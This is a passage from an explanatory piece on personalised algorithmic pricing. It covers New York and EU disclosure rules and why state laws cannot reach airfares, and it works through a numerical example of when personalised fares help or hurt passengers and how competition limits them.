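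Since November 2025, New York has generally required businesses that use a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to say so next to the price, with exceptions that include some financial companies. The European Union has had a similar rule since 2022 for prices personalised by automated decisions. Neither rule requires businesses to tell customers whether they are paying more or less than other people, so customers may have to compare prices on a second device to find out. Leff writes that several more states are passing laws on personalised pricing, but that these laws cannot apply to airlines because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating air fares.

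Personalised pricing can also lower some fares. Suppose a flight has two empty seats, and a business traveller would pay up to $400 for one and a student up to $150. If the airline has to charge both the same fare, it earns most by charging $400, and the student doesn't fly. With personalised fares, it can sell the student a seat for $150 and still charge the business traveller $400.

The result reverses if the business traveller would pay only $250. The airline's best single fare is then $150, because two tickets at $150 bring in more than one at $250. Personal fares would cost the business traveller $100 more and save the student nothing. Whether passengers gain therefore depends on what the airline would otherwise have charged, and a reviewer who sees only the extra revenue can't tell the two cases apart.

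Leff adds that competition should protect even a passenger who urgently needs to get to a funeral. If one airline tries to charge her $900, another can offer $700, and the first can respond with $500. This works only on routes with a real choice of airlines, and only if undercutting is profitable, which it wasn't for the umbrella shops. Personal offers could make undercutting more profitable, because competitors can't easily retaliate against discounts they can't see.
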